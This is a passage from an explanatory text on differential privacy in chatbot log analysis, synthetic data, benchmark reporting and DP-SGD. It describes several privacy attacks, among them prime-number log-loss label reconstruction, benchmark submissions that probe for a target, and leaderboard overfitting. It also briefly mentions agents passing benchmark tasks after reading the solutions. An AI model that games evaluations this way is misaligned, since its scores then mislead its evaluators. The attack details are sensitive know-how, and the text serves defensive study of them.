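Some systems let each person choose their own ε. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, found that a person's risk can then depend on what everyone else chooses. In the version they studied, a person who asks for a smaller ε appears in fewer training batches, and other people appear in more because the developer keeps the average batch size fixed. The program adjusts the sampling and the shared noise so that everyone's chosen (ε, δ) pair still holds, but the pair fixes only one point on the trade-off curve, and the rest of the curve can change.

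For people with ε = 8, the theoretical membership advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on other people's budgets, and was highest when many of them had chosen strict ones. A group of participants could therefore choose strict budgets to expose someone with a loose one, and a model owner who assigns the budgets could do the same. In experiments, such attacks succeeded against 62% of the targets. Kaiser and colleagues used an unusually small δ of 10⁻¹² to make the effect easier to measure.

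These attacks don't violate anyone's guarantee. On its own, ε = 8 allows an advantage of up to 0.999, so the target loses only protection beyond what was guaranteed. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a limit on this excess risk to each person's guarantee. The program could also vary how strongly it clips each person's gradient rather than how often it samples them, so that a person's curve doesn't depend on other people's choices.

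A person's choice of ε can reveal something about them, for example if people with a stigmatised illness ask for stricter protection. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) finds that the standard definition of individual budgets fails when people's data and their privacy demands are correlated. It proposes a definition that handles these correlations, but some algorithms that satisfy it can fail completely against a contrived adversary who knows the exact size of the dataset.

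### Keeping an account

A publisher who wants to limit total privacy loss has to keep a running record of its releases. Each entry needs the privacy unit, the neighbour convention and any cap on contributions, because the publisher can add entries only after converting them to the same unit. For example, a count of conversations with ε = 0.1 per conversation and a cap of five conversations per user has ε = 0.5 per user. Each entry should also name the algorithm and give its μ or full privacy curve, since adding up single (ε, δ) pairs overstates the total.

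The account also has to show whose data each release used. If each monthly count at ε = 0.5 covers only that month's users, someone who used the chatbot in two months has a total ε of 1 and a worst-case advantage of 0.24, while someone who used it all year has a total of 6 and a worst-case advantage of 0.91. If the account gives a single figure, it should be the one for someone who was in every release.

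Unpublished results count toward the total privacy loss if they influenced a publication. For example, if a developer uses the private logs to decide which topics to report, that choice reveals information about the logs, even if every published count is noisy.

Other organisations, such as Anna's pharmacy, her insurer and a second chatbot provider, may also have records showing that she takes antidepressants. If they all publish with DP and independent noise, their ε values add to the developer's, but nobody tracks the total and the developer cannot limit it. The developer's worst-case bound still limits what its own releases add, because anything the others have published becomes part of the adversary's baseline.

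Exact figures have no finite ε, so the account's total cannot include them. If the developer published an exact count of 411 just before Anna asked about antidepressants and an exact count of 412 just after, those counts already expose her, and adding noise to later releases cannot undo that. If only the 411 is public, a later noisy count still protects her at its stated ε, because a strong adversary would know the 411 anyway. The account should therefore list earlier exact releases with their dates, even though they have no finite ε to add.

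## Publishing datasets and chat logs

To tell the public about its users' conversations, the chatbot's developer could publish the conversations with names removed, summaries that a language model has written under privacy instructions, statistics with DP noise, or synthetic records generated with DP. Only the noisy statistics and the synthetic records have a finite ε, so calibration can bound the risk only for them.

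Removing names gives no finite ε because the rest of Anna's text remains. If the release contains a paragraph that only she wrote, that release would have had zero probability without her record, and zero multiplied by any e^ε is still zero. An acquaintance who recognises the paragraph knows for certain that she is in the data. Model-written summaries reveal less, but nobody can calculate how much one person's record changes the probability of a given summary.

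### Logs with the names removed

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Using a language model, they found personal information in 34.5% of the 1,242,109 messages. The most common subjects were work and education, daily habits, and mood. The median donor revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

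The inference test covered 1,057 of the donors. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which these people explicitly described themselves, then used Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to predict each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They report accuracy as a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model's predictions are right with the share of each group's members it identifies. The last two columns of the table convert their results into plain success rates.

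| Fact | F1 of the model | F1 of always naming the largest group | Model's correct guesses | Correct guesses from always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 | 52% | 40% |

The average gain over a blind guess is therefore 38 percentage points for country, but only 10 for gender and 12 for age. Accuracy varied widely between groups of people. The model recognised 89% of the men and half of the women, and it placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. It identified only 53% of the Pakistani users, but when it answered "Pakistan" it was right 98% of the time.

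Some of the success with countries may come from incomplete cleaning. According to the methods section, the software that tags names of places and organisations was used only to audit what people disclosed, so a message that mentioned Lagos could have stayed in the test. Language also reveals some people's countries, since most of the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. But a stronger model than Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024, might infer more. The test covers only one attacker, and without an ε there is no way to calculate how well the best one could do.

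### Summaries protected by rules of thumb

Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot Claude using a system called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers, with similar answers close together, and sorts them into clusters. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details as instructed. Clio then checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Finally, it arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

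Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees such as DP difficult to apply to such rich descriptions, so they tested the system instead. They audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the first findings, and the company released the aggregate data.

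Before the release, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Its criteria for a safe release come from draft European guidelines on anonymisation.

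A minimum size can fail even when the publisher applies it correctly. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster contains 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium frustration. The system suppresses the count for high frustration because it is too small, but a reader can find by subtraction that it is exactly one. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person or group. If each figure had its own noise, the subtraction would give only a rough estimate.

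Summaries that quote users are much riskier. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. Summaries made of example quotations leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta considers this high rate unsurprising for summaries that copy users' text. The result is little evidence about the risk from Clio, which paraphrases.

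Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete identifiers from the other summaries. The measured leakage fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But the deletion patterns covered strings that looked like the planted ones, so the test was easy for this defence to pass. Pattern matching would miss a description such as "the only midwife in the village". A cluster of 25 conversations may also come from far fewer than 25 people. Mehta calls the threshold a heuristic, not a formal privacy bound.

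The result of a privacy test also depends on which attackers the testers consider. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio against an attacker who can add conversations to the data. The attack recovered the illness with near certainty from up to 65% of artificial medical chats, but from only 2% when the copy used Claude models and processed 100,000 chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for what it would yield, partly because the attacker would not know in advance which period a study covers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial College audit did not rule it out. A DP guarantee would make this disagreement less important, because it holds even if the attacker wrote every record except the target's.

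### Topic counts with a known epsilon

Suppose the developer publishes the number of users who have asked about each topic on a list it drew up without looking at the logs. A language model reads each user's conversations and assigns them to at most three topics. This step uses none of the privacy budget if the model handles each user separately, because the noise added to the counts is large enough to hide any choice of three topics.

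The developer wants to limit A, the advantage in guessing whether a person used the chatbot, to 10 percentage points, which allows ε = 0.401. Removing one user changes the table's counts by at most 3 in total, so the noise scale is 3/0.401, or 7.5, which is also the expected error of each count. The expected error is 0.15% for a topic with 5,000 users and 37% for a topic with 20. In one release in twenty, the error in a given count would exceed 22, which is more than the smaller topic's 20 users, so the count for that topic is close to useless.

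The same noise gives different protection against other guesses. If an acquaintance knows that Anna uses the chatbot and wants to find out which topics she raised, changing the guess means replacing one possible record with another, and A can reach 20 points. If the acquaintance already knows her other topics and wants to find out only whether she raised antidepressants, a single count changes by 1, and A is at most 3.3 points.

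The developer might prefer to count conversations, since some people use the chatbot far more than others. If each conversation counts towards at most three topics, the same noise gives ε = 0.401 per conversation. For a user with 50 conversations, group privacy gives ε = 20, and A can reach 99.99 points. Even if all 50 were only about dialysis, A could reach 93 points, because they would raise the dialysis count by 50 while the noise averages 7.5.

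| What the developer counts | Noise scale | Worst-case A for a user with 50 conversations | Expected error, topic with a count of 5,000 | Expected error, topic with a count of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.15% | 37% |
| Conversations, no cap per user | 7.5 | 0.9999 | 0.15% | 37% |
| Conversations, at most 5 per user | 37 | 0.10 | 0.75% | 187% |
| Conversations, at most 50 per user | 374 | 0.10 | 7.5% | 1,870% |

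The developer could truthfully publish ε = 0.40 for either of the first two rows. Counting users gives everyone the intended protection with no extra loss of accuracy. If the number of conversations matters more, the developer has to choose between a low cap, which makes heavy users look like light ones, and a high cap, which requires a lot of noise.

### Finding the topics in private data

A fixed list misses topics that nobody thought of, and finding those is the main purpose of a system like Clio. Google's Urania does much the same job with a formal guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe three steps that spend privacy budget:

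- A private clustering algorithm finds the centres of the clusters. It does not publish which conversations belong to each one.
- Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
- A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords in each cluster.

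Another model call then writes the cluster's summary from these keywords alone. The summary is therefore post-processing and cannot weaken the guarantee, however badly the model follows its instructions. The earlier call reads conversations, but each conversation can change at most five keyword counts, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The total ε is the sum of the ε values of the three steps. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so the keyword counts use the same budget for a thousand clusters as for one. In the main experiments, the cluster sizes used an ε of 1, and building the keyword list from the private conversations used another 1. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table shows the total budgets and the corresponding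 guessing advantages, ignoring δ.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε per conversation | Worst-case A | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.9996 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.998 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.96 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.85 | 8% |

Without any noise, the same method recovered 91%. Liu and colleagues label the last row "high privacy", but an ε of 5 still permits a guessing advantage of 85 points for a single conversation. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the first row to 300 in the last. A language model chose Urania's summaries over the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. That isn't strong evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

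A much smaller ε is possible with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They report roughly 800 clusters at a total ε of at most 0.04. They also analysed a random sample of conversations, which improves privacy because any given conversation probably isn't in the sample. If each conversation has a 1% chance of selection and the selection is kept secret, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 for the sampled conversations has an ε of 0.04 for the full log.

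At ε = 0.04, the worst-case guessing advantage A is 1 point for a single conversation. The guarantee is per conversation, so for someone with 50 conversations, ε can reach 2 and A can reach 46 points. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google system, which analyses data from people's devices. Each device encrypts its data before uploading it. A language model then sorts each upload into categories inside sealed hardware that Google's staff cannot inspect, and only noisy counts leave the hardware. Outsiders can check which software processes the data and how much noise it adds. These protections reduce the risk that the organisation holding the raw logs misuses or loses them, which ε does not cover. But the privacy unit is a single upload,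 so the guarantee is weaker for someone whose device uploads data every day.

### Answering questions from a synthetic table

Cluster summaries are a poor source for detailed questions, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of such questions. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as symptom and suggested test, and then proposes a category for each conversation under each attribute. SHIP adds noise to the number of conversations in each category and keeps the categories whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. This may remove rare but important categories, so another model, given only the surviving categories and a general description of the data, suggests plausible additions. SHIP repeats the process within each category to create finer ones.

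Once every conversation is a row of categories, SHIP uses an algorithm called AIM to replace the real rows with synthetic ones. AIM repeatedly looks for a combination of attributes that its current model of the data fits badly, measures that combination with noise, and updates the model. The synthetic table has roughly the same patterns as the real one, and anyone can query it any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

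Chen and colleagues measured usefulness by having an AI agent answer factual questions from the released material alone. The guarantee covers one conversation. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the shares of correct answers were:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIP | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Categories without a hierarchy, based on the method of Cheu and colleagues | 45% | 46% | 45% |
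| Urania | 6% | 7% | 7% |

A larger ε raises these methods' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so most of their errors probably come from how they categorise and summarise conversations rather than from the noise. If so, a publisher has little reason to choose ε = 10 over ε = 1, and choosing ε = 1 lowers the worst-case A for one conversation from 0.99 to 0.24. The comparison favours SHIP, which receives the questions in advance, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. Chen and colleagues also note that their reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does.

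SHIP did badly on topic sequences, meaning which topics a conversation passed through and in what order. Even at ε = 10, the released table contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones. Most long sequences occur only once or twice, so they fall below the threshold even if each topic in them is common. The same problem made the counts inaccurate for hospital patients who took unusual routes through treatment.

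### Synthetic records and synthetic text

Synthetic tables preserve simple patterns better than complicated ones. Ganev and colleagues tested their version of AIM on four datasets with ε between 0.5 and 5. On average, about 0.3% of the synthetic records would have to change category for the distribution of a single attribute to match the real one. The figure was 2.2% for combinations of two attributes and 5.4% for combinations of three. A publisher should therefore test a synthetic dataset on the most detailed comparison it expects readers to make. If it publishes the result, it should count that test as a release from the private data.

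Ganev and colleagues reproduced a method for text that uses both AIM and DP-SGD. A model first describes each private document with a fixed set of attributes, such as subject and style. AIM produces a synthetic table of these attributes. DP-SGD then trains a language model on the private documents to write text that fits a given row of attributes. The language model writes new documents for the synthetic rows.

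The total ε has to cover both the table and the training. With 512 training steps, lowering the total ε from 8 to 1 requires about three times as much noise at each step. After training, the developer can generate any number of documents without increasing ε.

That ε covers only the documents used in these two steps, and it usually applies to one document at a time. If Anna wrote 20 of them, the published ε overstates her protection. The guarantee does not cover text the base model learned from before this training, so a synthetic conversation may still contain a real person's name or address from that text. If the developer reads the private documents to decide which attributes to use, the guarantee does not cover that choice.

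Synthetic text has no ε if the developer trains the model without DP, even though every sentence is new. Researchers can still measure some of the leakage. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) insert canaries into the training data and keep similar ones out. Older tests search the synthetic text for passages that resemble a canary, or count how often the canary's pairs of neighbouring words appear. Both tests can miss a record that slightly shifts the wording of the whole dataset without leaving a recognisable copy.

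Mitchell and colleagues therefore train a second model on the synthetic text and compare the probabilities it assigns to the inserted canaries and to the held-out ones. This test detected more leakage than the older tests. They express the result as an empirical μ, the value whose Gaussian trade-off curve matches the attack's true and false positive rates. A low empirical μ does not guarantee privacy, because a better attack might find more leakage.

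When the developer does use DP, such a test shows how close real leakage can come to the calculated limit. Ganev and colleagues ran their version of AIM 10,000 times on neighbouring datasets chosen to make the attack as easy as possible. The attack reached a μ of 0.50, and the guaranteed limit was 0.53.

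## Benchmark scores and other evaluation results

The chatbot's developer also wants to publish how many of the 1,000 private patient questions the chatbot answered correctly. An exact accuracy score can reveal whether a particular question is in the test, even though it averages over all the questions. Suppose the developer also tests other companies' models on the same questions, and one company knows exactly what Anna asked. That company can submit a model that answers her question correctly and gets every other question wrong. If the developer reports the exact score, the company learns whether her question is in the test, because the model scores 0.1% if it is and 0% if it is not.

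Log loss, which grades a model on the probability it assigned to each correct answer, can reveal far more. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* that a single exact log-loss score can reveal the correct answer to every item. This is serious if the items are patients' records and the answers are yes/no diagnoses. For two patients, an attacker submits 5/7 and 11/13 as the probabilities of "yes". The score depends only on the product of the probabilities given to the true answers, which is 55/91 if both patients have the disease, 10/91 if only the first does, 22/91 if only the second does and 4/91 if neither does. For more patients, the attacker uses more pairs of primes that differ by 2. Each set of diagnoses still gives a different score, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation. In a competition that allows two attempts,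 a contestant could work out the answers from the first score and submit them as the second attempt.

Rounding limits this leak but does not stop it. A score with 1,000 possible values can still reveal nine yes/no diagnoses, which have 512 possible combinations. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) describes attacks that succeed even when the publisher adds noise, as long as the noise stays within a known limit. The attacks space the possible scores further apart than the noise can reach, which they can do because log loss has no maximum. To get a DP guarantee for log loss, a publisher has to cap each item's loss and scale the noise to that cap.

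### A submission that looks for its target

Some benchmarks give the submitted algorithm the whole private dataset at once. Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data*, point out that the algorithm can then reveal the answer to any yes/no question about the data through its accuracy, by performing well if the answer is yes and badly if it is no. The score changes by many points instead of 0.1, so rounding doesn't hide the difference.

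They applied this to a face-recognition benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies submit algorithms that match a photo against a private gallery, which may contain mugshots or photos of visa applicants and border crossings. An attacker submits an algorithm that includes a photo of the target. For each search, the algorithm checks whether the target is in the gallery. If so, it runs an accurate face-recognition model on the search, and otherwise it runs an inaccurate one.

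Goldberg and colleagues simulated the benchmark with public photos of celebrities and an open-source recognition model, rather than attacking the real one. The attack identified 98 of the 100 people in the gallery, with a false positive rate of 0.00. It still worked well when they weakened the recognition model. They disclosed the vulnerability to NIST, which took steps to make it harder to exploit. They note that the attack reveals only membership, not biographical details or the date of a photo, but membership in a gallery of mugshots does reveal an arrest.

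The chatbot's developer can prevent this version of the attack by giving each question to a fresh copy of the model, with no shared memory, files or network access. The copies then cannot detect that Anna's question is missing and answer the other 999 wrong in response, whereas an AI agent that can save notes between questions could do so.

### When noise costs almost nothing

If the developer scores each question separately, replacing one question changes the accuracy by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 questions. At ε = 1, Laplace noise therefore adds an expected error of 0.1 points.

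Sampling error already makes the score much less certain than the privacy noise does, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a different result. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points. Adding the privacy noise raises the total to 1.27 points. Capping the guessing advantage A at 10 points requires ε = 0.40, at which the expected error from the noise is still only 0.25 points.

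Privacy noise matters more in small tests. At ε = 1, a separate score for a category of 20 questions has an expected noise error of 5 points, compared with a sampling error of 9 points.

Protecting a patient who wrote several questions also requires more noise. If 40 patients wrote 25 questions each, replacing one patient can change the score by 2.5 points. Capping A at 10 points for each patient then gives an expected error of 6.2 points.

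### When one record can change every prediction

In network data, the 1/n limit can fail even if the submission is honest. For example, a bank might test fraud detectors on accounts linked by payments. A detector may judge an account by its neighbours, so changing one account's links can change the predictions for all the others.

Goldberg and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fraudulent record above a random honest one. If the detector judges each record separately, replacing one of n₀ honest records changes the AUC by at most 1/n₀. In a network, the AUC can change by up to 1, its entire range. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would then have an expected error of 100 percentage points.

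Two methods of reducing the noise error were tested on four networks. One splits the honest records into groups, scores the detector on each group and averages the results. With five groups, a record can change the average by at most a fifth of the scale, so the expected noise error at ε = 5 is 4 points. But splitting the network cuts the links between groups, which raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

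The other method generates a synthetic network from noisy statistics. A simple model of the network still worked despite the noise, but it missed much of the structure that detectors rely on. More detailed models could capture that structure, but the noise distorted them too much. In one illustration with 50 links, the noise removed 42 of them and added 50 false ones.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that current methods don't give useful results under DP. They found one exception, a sparse network of Bitcoin transactions on which the splitting method worked well at ε = 5. That budget still allows a worst-case A of 85 points, and the guarantee covers only the honest records. Protecting the fraudulent records would be harder because the network had only 11, and replacing one of them could change the AUC by 9 points even if the detector ignored all links.

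### Two hundred scores from the same questions

Suppose the chatbot's developer publishes the accuracy of 200 models on the same 1,000 questions. If it splits ε = 1 equally among the scores, each gets ε = 0.005, and the expected error per score rises from 0.1 to 20 percentage points, which makes the scores useless for comparing models.

Gaussian noise does much better because its total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of scores. One question can change each score by 0.1 points, so adding noise with a standard deviation of σ points to each of the 200 scores gives μ = 0.1 × √200/σ, or about 1.41/σ.

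| Noise in each score (σ) | μ | Highest membership advantage | 95% margin of noise when comparing two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.83 | 0.84 | 1.4 points |
| 1 point | 1.41 | 0.52 | 2.8 points |
| 2 points | 0.71 | 0.28 | 5.5 points |
| 5.6 points | 0.25 | 0.10 | 15.6 points |

Noise of 1.15 points would limit the membership advantage to 0.46, the same limit that a pure guarantee of ε = 1 gives. A developer who sets a limit on membership advantage instead of ε can therefore publish all 200 scores with errors of about one point, but would have to report an ε above 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

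Noise of 1 or 2 points is acceptable for telling a good model from a poor one, but it can reorder models with similar scores. Using more questions greatly reduces the noise needed. With 10,000, the developer could keep the membership advantage at 0.10 with noise of only 0.56 points. Rotating between four sets of 250 questions would weaken privacy. Each question would count towards 50 scores instead of 200, but it could change each of them four times as much, so μ would double.

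If readers only need to know which model is best, the developer can add noise to all the scores and publish only the winner's name. The total ε doesn't depend on the number of models. With Laplace noise of 0.2 points per score, ε = 1, and the named winner scores, on average, at most about one point below the best model on this test. Goldberg and colleagues describe this option with half as much noise, which would double ε here because replacing one question can raise one model's score while lowering another's.

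### The same noise against overfitting

Benchmark owners have a second reason to add noise. Developers who see their scores, adjust their models and submit again may fit their models to the particular test questions, even without seeing those questions.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that reusing a holdout set can inflate accuracy scores. Its experiment split 20,000 records evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

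DP helps because an analyst cannot use published results to fit the quirks of the sample if those results barely depend on any one record. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established this connection. In the 2015 version, a total pure ε of 0.05 and about 1,900 test items are enough to keep a model's accuracy on the test within 5 points of its accuracy on new items, with 95% probability, even if the developer chose the model after seeing earlier results.

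An ε of 0.05 limits the guessing advantage A to about 1.2 points, so noise that meets this standard also protects people well. A total ε of 1 may be acceptable for privacy but is too large for this proof. Meeting the standard also reduces accuracy. With 1,900 items, one score at ε = 0.05 has an expected noise error of 1 point, and ten scores sharing that budget have expected errors of 10 points each.

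To answer more questions, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which makes a holdout set reusable:

- It compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set, adding noise to the comparison.
- If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

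Only the answers that detect overfitting use up ε, so the algorithm can check a very large number of models that don't overfit. In the experiment with random labels, it kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. When 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

For the chatbot's test, the developer could use a public set of practice questions in place of the training set. With 1,000 private questions and a noise scale of 1 point, each detected case of overfitting would use up an ε of 0.2. But the version that Dwork and colleagues analysed adds more noise to the comparison than to the answers. With a threshold of 4 points, it would wrongly flag at least a fifth of sound models. These false flags would soon exhaust the budget, so the method needs a larger test than this one.

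### Leaderboards with many criteria

Reusing benchmarks has caused less overfitting in practice than the theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. A common explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm (2015) enforces this by publishing a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin. The number of test items required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

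Allouah and Duchi showed in September 2026 that this protection can fail when a leaderboard reports several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks. Readers who weight the criteria differently prefer different models, so many more submissions can count as a new best, and each one reveals something about the test. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the required test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. When submissions rise from 1,000 to 1 million, the logarithm doubles, while the square root increases about 32-fold. In the worst case, the square-root growth remains even if the leaderboard names only the best model for each weighting.

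They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker took two existing models and submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of the two answers each question. It kept the rules that scored well and combined them by majority vote into a final submission. The leaderboard used one of two policies. The first published a submission's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The second published only new records in the overall score.

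The final submission counted as a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Averaged over the benchmarks, this happened in 95% of trials when the leaderboard showed task scores and in 49% when it showed only the overall score. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the rates were 99% and 1%. The final submission never ranked first on the held-out questions.

The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth, far more than a typical developer makes. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. A benchmark owner can reduce the risk by limiting comparisons to one criterion at a time, for which the worst case is much milder. Allouah and Duchi also propose a DP version of the Ladder that publishes a set of task scores only if the set clearly improves the best result under some weighting. Its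 noise grows with the square root of the number of publications it allows, as in the example with 200 scores.

### People, test items and validity

Benchmark owners often also want to keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. This problem, called contamination, is separate from privacy. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live questions secret to prevent contamination, but publishes its methods, results and some unused examples.

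Neither noise nor secrecy ensures that the questions are good. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers need to see each model's result on each question. The paper describes two possible problems that an overall score would hide. In its collection of 10.7 million responses, strong models fail some questions more often than weak models do, which may indicate an error in the question or answer key. In a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which others, the questions fell into clusters that matched the correct answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf", so some models may have scored well because they favoured a particular animal.

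Publishing results for each question is much worse for privacy than publishing an overall score. Someone can submit a model designed to answer correctly only when the patient mentions being pregnant, and the published results then show which questions came from those patients. Twenty such submissions, each testing for a different fact, would reveal twenty facts about each patient. That could be enough to identify many of them by matching these facts to other records, as Sweeney did with voter rolls.

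Adding noise can't make these results private and keep them useful. For one model at ε = 1, the developer could randomise each published result so that it is correct 73% of the time. Dividing the same budget equally among 200 models would lower that to 50.1%.

Releasing per-question results can also expose the answer key. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a company can submit "A" for every question, then "B", then "C", and work out every answer from the three lists of results.

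Full transcripts record everything a model read, wrote and did, so they expose the questions and any patient's words in them, and they have no finite ε. But they are the best evidence of whether a score is valid, especially for AI agents. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a language model to check whether an agent had access to the answers. It gives its most serious rating when an agent passed a task after reading the solution, for example in a file or online.

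Such leaks also inflate the scores of agents that search the web, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). The paper recommends publishing agents' search queries and the URLs they found, while tightly controlling access to the test questions. These recommendations can conflict, because a search query may repeat a test question, and later agents can find it in the published transcript.

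If no real people appear in the test, the owner has to balance only secrecy and validity. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, uses synthetic tasks. Its release plan includes a summary for each scenario and removes login details and file paths. If a test used real patients' questions, removing identifiers would not be enough to protect the patients' privacy.

*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 241 recordings of agents using phones and computers, with 4,080 screenshots. The researchers published 121 of the recordings and withheld the other 120 because some show real private information. To evaluate outside models on the withheld recordings, they run the tests themselves and return only overall metrics, with no screenshots, recordings or individual predictions.

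They don't mention adding noise to these metrics, although the added error would be tolerable for a few scores. The withheld recordings contain 2,078 screenshots, with at most 30 from each recording. One recording could therefore change a screenshot-level accuracy by up to about 1.4 points, which is also the expected error from the noise at ε = 1.

The larger risk arises before scoring, when Wang and colleagues send the private screenshots to the operator of an outside model they want to test. The operator must agree not to keep the screenshots or train on them, but ε gives no protection if the operator is dishonest, just as it gives none if logs are stolen.

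The 2026 paper on item-level data suggests several compromises, including held-out questions, access for verified researchers and publication after an embargo. An embargo works for questions that must stay secret only while the test is in use, but a patient's diagnosis remains private after that. The chatbot's developer could instead write some test questions itself and publish every result and transcript for them, while publishing only overall scores with added noise for the patients' questions. Readers could use the invented questions to check the scoring method and look for shortcuts, but they could not find a faulty question among the private ones.

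## Trained models: what the bound covers and where it stops being useful

The chatbot's developer also wants to release the language model it fine-tuned on users' conversations. One conversation can affect all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody has a useful general limit on the size of that effect after ordinary training. The developer therefore can't calculate how much noise to add to the finished model. DP-SGD avoids this problem by limiting each example's influence, and adding noise, at every step of training.

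### A single training step

For each training example, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to adjust the model to predict that example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and adjusts the model accordingly. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, describe the private version:

- The program puts each example in the batch independently, with the same small probability q.
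- It clips the gradients, scaling down any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
- It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
- It usually divides the noisy total by the batch size before updating the model.

Clipping ensures that one example can change the total by at most C. This bounds the step's sensitivity, so for an example in the batch, the step satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ.

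The division can weaken this guarantee, because many programs divide by the actual batch size or by a number that depends on the size of the dataset. Under add/remove, these sizes differ between neighbouring datasets, so the spread of the noise differs slightly too, and an attacker can detect the difference if the model has enough parameters. Wang and colleagues calculate that, in some cases, an attack that misses half of the members can have a false positive rate below 20%, while the usual analysis puts it above 40%. They also tested four published implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the usual analysis allows. Dividing by a fixed public number avoids the problem, because it is only post-processing.

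### From one step to 100,000

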